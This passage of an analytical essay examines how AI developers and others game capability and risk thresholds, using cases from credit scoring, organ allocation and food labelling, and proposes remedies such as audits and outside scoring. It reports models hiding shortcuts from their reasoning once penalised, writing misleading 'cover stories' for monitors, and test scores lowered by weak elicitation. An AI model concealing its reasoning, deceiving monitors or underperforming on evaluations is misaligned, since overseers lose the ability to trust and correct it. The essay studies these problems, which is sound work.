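According to GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policy began with strict requirements that the company could relax if others were careless, while version 3.0 begins with looser requirements that tighten if others are careful or if Anthropic is well ahead. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate research, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it promises to match them and to delay its own models until it does. Mowshowitz observes that these commitments don't cover the most likely situation, in which a close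 competitor has weaker safeguards.

### "Experimental" and "not frontier"

Companies also have to decide which releases call for a full safety report. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual document describing its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the document when the model became generally available. The public could already use the model, so the "experimental" label reflected how finished the product was and gave little indication of who might be exposed to any danger. Google published a short version of the document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including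 some by outside testers.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had a reasonable case, since the model was no more capable overall than others it had already assessed. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it decides whether a new model needs a fresh risk analysis. But a developer that decides which of its own models count as "frontier" can avoid publishing the evidence that would show whether it decided correctly.

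These two disputes were about documents, and both companies said they had tested their models. A dispute in February 2026 was about the safeguards themselves. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating required safeguards under OpenAI's own policy against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. California's SB 53 had come into force the month before, so a company that ignored its published policy could now be breaking the law.

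OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguously worded and that it had meant these safeguards to apply only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It had no definitive test of that ability, but indirect tests and its experts' judgement suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

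OpenAI may always have intended this reading, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do harm unnoticed. However, the company wrote the rule, interpreted it after the model had crossed one threshold, and then judged that the model did not meet a second condition, which the company could not measure directly. A policy written in advance restricts a company much less if the company can decide what it means after a model has crossed a threshold. Boeing's engineers similarly kept a more powerful MCAS in its original hazard class, though OpenAI, unlike Boeing, explained its reasoning publicly when it released the model.

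Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change a threshold or find another way to ignore it when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it falls short. Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 supports the second prediction. He would still prefer companies to keep to a threshold even when they believe a particular case should not count.

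### Penalising what a model admits

AI models can respond similarly to scoring during training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning.

Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall does not show that it took fewer shortcuts overall. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

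The penalty fell partly on the evidence of a problem, which made the evidence less reliable. The result involved no threshold and does not show how companies behave, but it matters for capability thresholds because testers read a model's reasoning to check whether it is holding back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

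### Declaring a threshold met

One of Karnofsky's arguments for the 2026 rewrite was that a company would describe its risks more honestly if an unwelcome finding did not force it to stop. An early test came in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research threshold. Karnofsky had expected that meeting the nearest equivalent in the old policy, the upper research threshold, would force a pause or slowdown. Under the new policy, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

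The announcement fits his argument. The company made it despite having clarified the threshold twice that year, once in July to exclude cases where progress was fast but not speeding up. Outsiders held a similar view. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

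But Anthropic had another reason to be candid. It made the announcement in a prospectus, and a company that leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus can be liable to its investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. He reports that the first version, on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might not notice a large acceleration until after it had happened, and that a week later the company added that this had already occurred.

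The finding has few automatic consequences. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical work on AI development, use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, and do more security research and testing. It has promised to delay its models only if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. The rule that can require an outside review applies only to reports on a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its finding on models it expects to build.

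### Models that stay inside the company

By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, and reports that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

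If the companies are holding models back, they are doing what capability thresholds were meant to make them do. But Mills's sources are anonymous, and her report does not link any delay to a particular threshold. The companies may simply be worried, or unable to make the models reliable enough to sell. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic described a more specific change in behaviour. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow time for better security, but did not say whether its policy had required the delay.

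A company can also avoid any requirement that applies only to releases by keeping a model internal. It can still use the model for its own research, where the model may have access to valuable systems and face fewer restrictions than a public product. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Its policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

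## Which changes to a threshold reduce gaming?

A rule-maker who expects gaming can move the threshold, change what counts towards the score, reduce the reward for crossing, or have someone else do the scoring. Each change can reduce gaming in the right conditions, but each also has drawbacks, often for people who were not gaming.

### Raising the threshold

As the first section showed, a lender can raise its threshold to keep out borrowers who would otherwise pay to reach it, but honest borrowers then have to pay to pass. Suppose the threshold rises from 620 to 640, while passing is still worth 1,000 and each point still costs 50. A borrower at 639 pays 50 to pass, and one at 621 pays 950. A borrower at 620 would have to pay 1,000 to gain 1,000, and may drop out.

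With 100 borrowers at each score, those from 621 to 639 spend a total of 950,000, the same amount that borrowers from 601 to 619 spent when the threshold was 620. The lender has kept out the riskier group, but the waste is as large as before and sounder borrowers now bear it.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define a threshold's *social burden* as the average amount that people who deserve to pass would have to spend to do so. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a decision-maker can improve its accuracy against gaming only by increasing the social burden. Raising the threshold improves accuracy until the decision-maker turns away too many good applicants. The most accurate threshold is therefore the most burdensome one worth considering, and Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should usually choose a lower one.

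Raising a threshold can also burden some groups more than others. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A higher threshold therefore widens the gap in the effort the two groups need to pass, even if each point takes everyone the same effort. This finding combines real scores with an assumption about how much effort a point takes.

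AI developers want a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, so for them the equivalent is a safety margin below the capability threshold. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can score 80% on some test, and weak elicitation can lower its measured score by up to 10 points. Safeguards that begin at 70% will cover every dangerous model. They will also cover a thoroughly tested model that scores 72%, and will block some of its users' harmless requests even though the model isn't dangerous.

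A margin works only if someone knows how far the result can move, which is partly why Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in 2024. Each extra point takes a borrower more effort, but a developer that runs its own tests may find it almost as easy to lower its result by 20 points as by 10.

### Giving less weight to inputs that are cheap to alter

Frankel and Kartik show that a decision-maker should give manipulable data less weight than its accuracy seems to justify. In one of their examples, a lender that ignores gaming gives a score a weight of 1. Once borrowers respond, the lender might settle on 0.7, the weight that best fits the behaviour it produces, but the best weight to announce in advance is even lower.

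Some invented numbers that fit this example show why. Suppose borrowers' true quality has a variance of 1. Each borrower also has a knack for gaming, unrelated to quality, with a variance of 0.875, and shifts their score by the weight times this knack. If the lender uses a weight of *w*, its average squared error is

error = (1 − *w*)² + 0.875*w*⁴

The first term is the loss from underusing honest information, and the second is the distortion from gaming. The error is 0.875 at a weight of 1, 0.300 at 0.7 and 0.273 at 0.6.

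The lender will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.6. Borrowers game less at that weight, so their scores become more reliable, and a weight of 0.76 would now fit the data better. If the lender raises the weight, the gaming returns. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* gives search engines and government programmes as examples of decision-makers that could commit to a lower weight. Competing lenders would find this harder, because one that ignores useful information may lose business to one that uses it.

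*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the best test of this remedy, a field experiment in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that lenders use to assess them by how they use their phones. The researchers built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. Instead of lending money, the app paid people according to its estimate of a characteristic such as their income, which they had already reported in a survey.

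For the first few weeks the app mostly recorded behaviour. It then offered random payments for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to measure how easily people could change each one. Payment had 49 times as strong an effect on the number of texts people sent as on the number of people they called during the working day. To imitate how real borrowers would learn tricks over time, the team held focus groups on the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed the subject with every participant, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

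In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. Some faced a standard rule, and others a robust rule that accounted for how easily people could change each behaviour. High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, and it used evening texts instead of incoming texts because they are harder to manipulate. It reduced the reward for outgoing calls much less, from 0.625 cents to 0.542.

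The researchers also varied whether participants saw the exact rule or only the goal. The table gives the typical error in a weekly payment, across all the characteristics the app tried to guess:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody games (estimated from earlier weeks) | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Participants know only the goal | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants see the exact rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

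Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it increased the error by only 9.3%. With full disclosure, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, although the difference for income alone was not statistically significant. The robust rule is slightly worse when nobody games (first row).

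The experiment does not show how well the method would work at a threshold, because phone use predicted income only weakly and payments rose smoothly with the score. It does suggest that simpler fixes work less well. In the researchers' simulations, excluding the behaviours that were easiest to manipulate discarded useful information and sometimes made predictions worse. Retraining the standard rule each time people adapted brought its performance close to the robust rule's after about four rounds, but it then got worse.

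Anagnostides and colleagues want heart allocation to depend more on facts that doctors cannot easily alter, and less on devices and time spent waiting. But no laboratory test ranks heart patients well, so a patient's treatment is still useful information.

Some capability tests are also easier to influence than others. Claude Mythos 5 lost marks on a virus-planning task just because it gave shorter answers. A developer could adapt the Kenyan method by asking some of its staff to test a model and produce the lowest score they could defend, then giving less weight to the tests whose results fell furthest. Trials in which specialists work with the model are probably harder to influence, but they are slow, and chance can greatly affect the results of small ones.

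### Replacing one large step with smaller ones

The lender could also replace its single discount of 1,000 with ten discounts of 100, one at every tenth point from 530 to 620. If points still cost 50 each, only borrowers one point below a step have a reason to raise their scores. Total spending on extra points falls from 950,000 to 50,000.

If each point costs 5, however, a borrower can spend 50 to gain ten points and receive another 100. Everyone from 530 to 619 then climbs to 620, as they would have for the single discount. A smooth reward of 10 per point has the same weakness. The German banks that understated their borrowers' risk did so under a capital requirement with no steps.

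One way to soften a step in organ allocation is to give treated patients partial instead of full priority. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer model a planner who reserves a share of organs for patients receiving a treatment and gives the rest to everyone else. In their model, the treatment helps very sick patients and harms healthier ones. If each patient's treatment is chosen purely in that patient's interest, the best share is the largest one that gives healthier patients no reason to take the treatment.

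Suppose 50 very sick and 40 healthier patients are waiting for 30 organs. A healthier patient can expect to live 10 years with a transplant and 6 without one, or 5 if they go without one after having treatment they didn't need. The planner reserves 20 organs for treated patients and the other 10 for untreated patients. If only the very sick take the treatment, treated patients have a 40% chance of a transplant and untreated patients have a 25% chance. A healthier patient can then expect to live 7 years with or without the treatment, so has nothing to gain from taking it.

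Now suppose treated patients get all 30 organs. Healthier patients have no chance without the treatment, so they all take it. Everyone then has a one in three chance of an organ. The very sick receive about 17 organs, instead of the 20 they get under partial priority, and 40 healthier patients undergo a harmful treatment. The drawback of partial priority is that 10 organs go to healthier patients, although the planner knows sicker ones would benefit more.

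Some safety regulators already use more than one threshold. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A small change in the estimate therefore cannot move a plant directly from unacceptable to broadly acceptable.

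For AI models, the equivalent is a series of intermediate warning levels. A threshold such as CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, describes an end point. Testers cannot ethically check for it by having people build the weapon, and a developer can conclude that a model falls short by pointing to one missing skill. Warning levels could cover the parts of building a weapon that testers can measure.

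A developer could add levels below the final threshold, for instance by committing to filter a subject more strictly once biologists using the model can produce, in 16 hours, a plan that would otherwise take 50 working days. The plans from Anthropic's rice-fungus trial would have met that test on average, so the extra biology filters on Claude Fable 5 would have been compulsory rather than voluntary. Each lower level would also require less of the developer than the final threshold, so it would have less reason to deny reaching one. But more levels create more boundaries to argue about, and some safeguards will cover models that were never dangerous.

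### Outside scorers and random audits

When New York had teachers from other schools mark its Regents exams, score inflation at the pass mark almost disappeared. But outside scoring takes time and money, and outsiders may know less about the case. Random audits take less of both because an auditor checks only some of the scores, but the penalty must be large enough to make up for the cases nobody checks.

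Let *G* be the net gain from gaming, *a* the chance of an audit and *d* the chance that an audit detects the gaming. If the penalty is *F*, the expected penalty is *a* × *d* × *F*. Gaming stops paying when

*F* > *G* / (*a* × *d*)

The borrower at 619 gains the most from crossing the original threshold, a net 950. If audits detect 80% of gaming, the lender needs these penalties:

| Share of cases audited | Penalty must exceed |
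|---|---|
| 1% | 118,750 |
| 5% | 23,750 |
| 20% | 5,938 |
| 100% | 1,188 |

The calculation assumes that a caught borrower keeps the loan discount. If the lender took it back, the penalty could be 1,000 lower.

Rare audits save money on inspectors, and a larger fine costs nothing to write into a contract, but few borrowers could pay 118,750, and a court might refuse to enforce it. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn 2% of the honest borrowers they check, one honest borrower in 5,000 would owe 118,750 at a 1% audit rate, while one in 250 would owe about 6,000 at a 20% rate.

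Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits for heart transplant centres, with a penalty if a board finds that a patient's device was not clinically justified. They cite theoretical work in which a few checks are very effective, but warn that badly designed audits could have unintended consequences. For example, a doctor who fears a penalty might withhold a device from a patient who needs it. Audits alone also do not stop gaming, since the European bank whose loan officers kept retrying their ratings already inspected a random sample of files.

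AI developers release too few models for auditors to check a random 5% of them. A company with ten releases a year would have a 60% chance of going a whole year without an audit. It makes more sense to check every important model but select the tests at random. Suppose a developer submits results from 40 tests, and weak elicitation has lowered four of the scores. If outsiders repeat eight tests chosen at random, they have a 61% chance of picking at least one of those four. The outsiders would need access to a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, which creates a security risk.

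Published risk reports let outsiders do a weaker form of re-scoring, by checking whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. But outsiders cannot tell how hard the testers tried unless the report includes the methods and raw results, and some of that material would help competitors or attackers.

### Scoring the whole system

To prevent splitting, a rule can score all the parts that work together as one system, including any component they share, as the correct calculation for the petrol tank did. For the "read-only" invoice agent, that means assessing the entire path from invoice to payment.

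Some scores, such as the computation used to train a model, can be added across several models, but scores for ability cannot. Suppose a dangerous task has two steps. One model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. Each completes the whole task alone 9% of the time, but if each does the step it is good at, they succeed 81% of the time. Adding their scores would give only 18%, so testers have to try the models together.

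Such testing quickly becomes expensive, since ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A developer also does not control which other companies' models its customers use. It could at least test each new model with the tools and models it sells alongside it.

The rule-maker must also decide where a system ends. If all systems with the same owner count as one, 30 harmless programs that score 1 each will exceed a limit of 10. If systems count as one only when they exchange data directly, a team can avoid the limit by passing the data through a spreadsheet. A better test is whether the output of one part can affect what another part does, even through a person who approves it without looking. Applying that test takes judgement, so the scored party can dispute where the system ends.

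There is little evidence on how well such rules work. Nvidia responded to the American limit on performance density with a single, much weaker chip, but it might not have split a chip even without that limit.

### Making improvement the easier route

In June 2016, Chile began requiring warning labels on packaged foods that contained more than 22.5 grams of sugar or 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. The rules also set limits for sodium and saturated fat. Barahona, Otero and Otero studied breakfast cereals in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (2023). About 60% of the cereals received at least one label.

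Many manufacturers changed their recipes to land just below the limits. Sugar concentration fell by 11.5% and calorie concentration by 2.8%. These figures come from the nutrition tables on packets, but a laboratory can check them by testing any box from a shop. The cluster of products just below the limits looks like the cluster of scores at the Regents pass mark, yet it mostly reflects real improvement, because the simplest way to lower a cereal's sugar figure is to use less sugar.

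Manufacturers also had a lot to gain from avoiding a label. Demand for cereals that shoppers had wrongly believed to be low in sugar and calories fell 40%, relative to unlabelled cereals, once they carried one. Using a model of the market, Barahona and colleagues estimate that consumers benefited 70% more than if manufacturers had kept their recipes and prices the same. However, unlabelled cereals became 5.5% more expensive relative to labelled ones.

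Manufacturers tend to stop just below a limit, so where it is set determines how much they improve their products. In the model, a limit lower than the one that best informs shoppers would cut sugar intake by a further 38% and increase the benefit to consumers by 20%, because it gives manufacturers more reason to change their recipes. If the limit were too low, manufacturers would presumably accept the label instead. Chile tightened its limits in 2018 and again in 2019.

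The later *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) covers other kinds of food as well. Shoppers' sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%. The amount of bunching varied widely between categories, consistent with differences in the cost of changing a recipe. A threshold like Chile's should therefore work best where improvement is cheap and the measurement is hard to fake. Because the threshold covers only what it measures, a manufacturer could still replace sugar with another ingredient that is no healthier.

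This remedy works poorly for capability thresholds, because much of what makes a model dangerous also makes it useful. A cereal maker can remove sugar and still sell cereal, but a developer that wants a lower capability score has to build a worse model or test it less thoroughly. Safeguards can reduce the risk, but they do not change what the underlying model can do.

A second threshold could therefore apply to the safeguards. For example, a developer might be allowed to release a highly capable model only if skilled outsiders fail to get past its filters in 1,000 hours. This would encourage the developer to improve the filters. The developer could still game this threshold by hiring weak attackers or by blocking only the tricks they are known to use, so someone else should choose the attackers and vary their methods from test to test.

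### Milder consequences

A rule-maker can also discourage gaming by reducing the benefit of staying on the favourable side of a threshold. For an AI developer, much of that benefit is avoiding what the policy requires once a model crosses the threshold. This is partly why, in 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI suggests that the company could have made more firm commitments that burdened it relatively little, such as requiring board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability, or guaranteeing minimum staffing or funding for safety goals.

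One objection is that milder consequences also weaken the reason to act, including the kind of pressure that led Anthropic to build its classifiers. GovAI also argues that a pause would have credibly shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to respond.

Whether a strict rule prevents more harm than a mild one depends on how often developers would admit to crossing the threshold under each. Suppose a strict rule prevents 90% of the harm from a dangerous model if the developer admits the crossing, and a mild rule prevents 40%. If developers would admit to 30% of crossings under the strict rule and 90% under the mild one, the strict rule prevents 27% of the harm overall and the mild rule prevents 36%. If they would admit to half of the crossings under the strict rule, it prevents 45%, more than the mild rule. Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers.

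Thresholds for risk itself, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe, raise the same problem. Koessler and colleagues think companies should set them, but should use them mainly to help decide where to put capability thresholds. Because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a strict limit would reward a company for producing artificially low ones, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. However, two of the advantages they list for risk thresholds are preventing motivated reasoning and making sure companies act on their results. A company loses part of both if it treats its limit as one consideration among several.

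The objection is weaker if the consequences depend on who makes the finding. A developer's own finding could trigger mild steps, such as publishing the evidence and paying for an outside test, so the developer would lose little by being honest. An outside panel's finding could trigger severe ones, because the developer would not control the result. The panel would need close access to unreleased models and the authority to delay their release. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that broader outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to use them.
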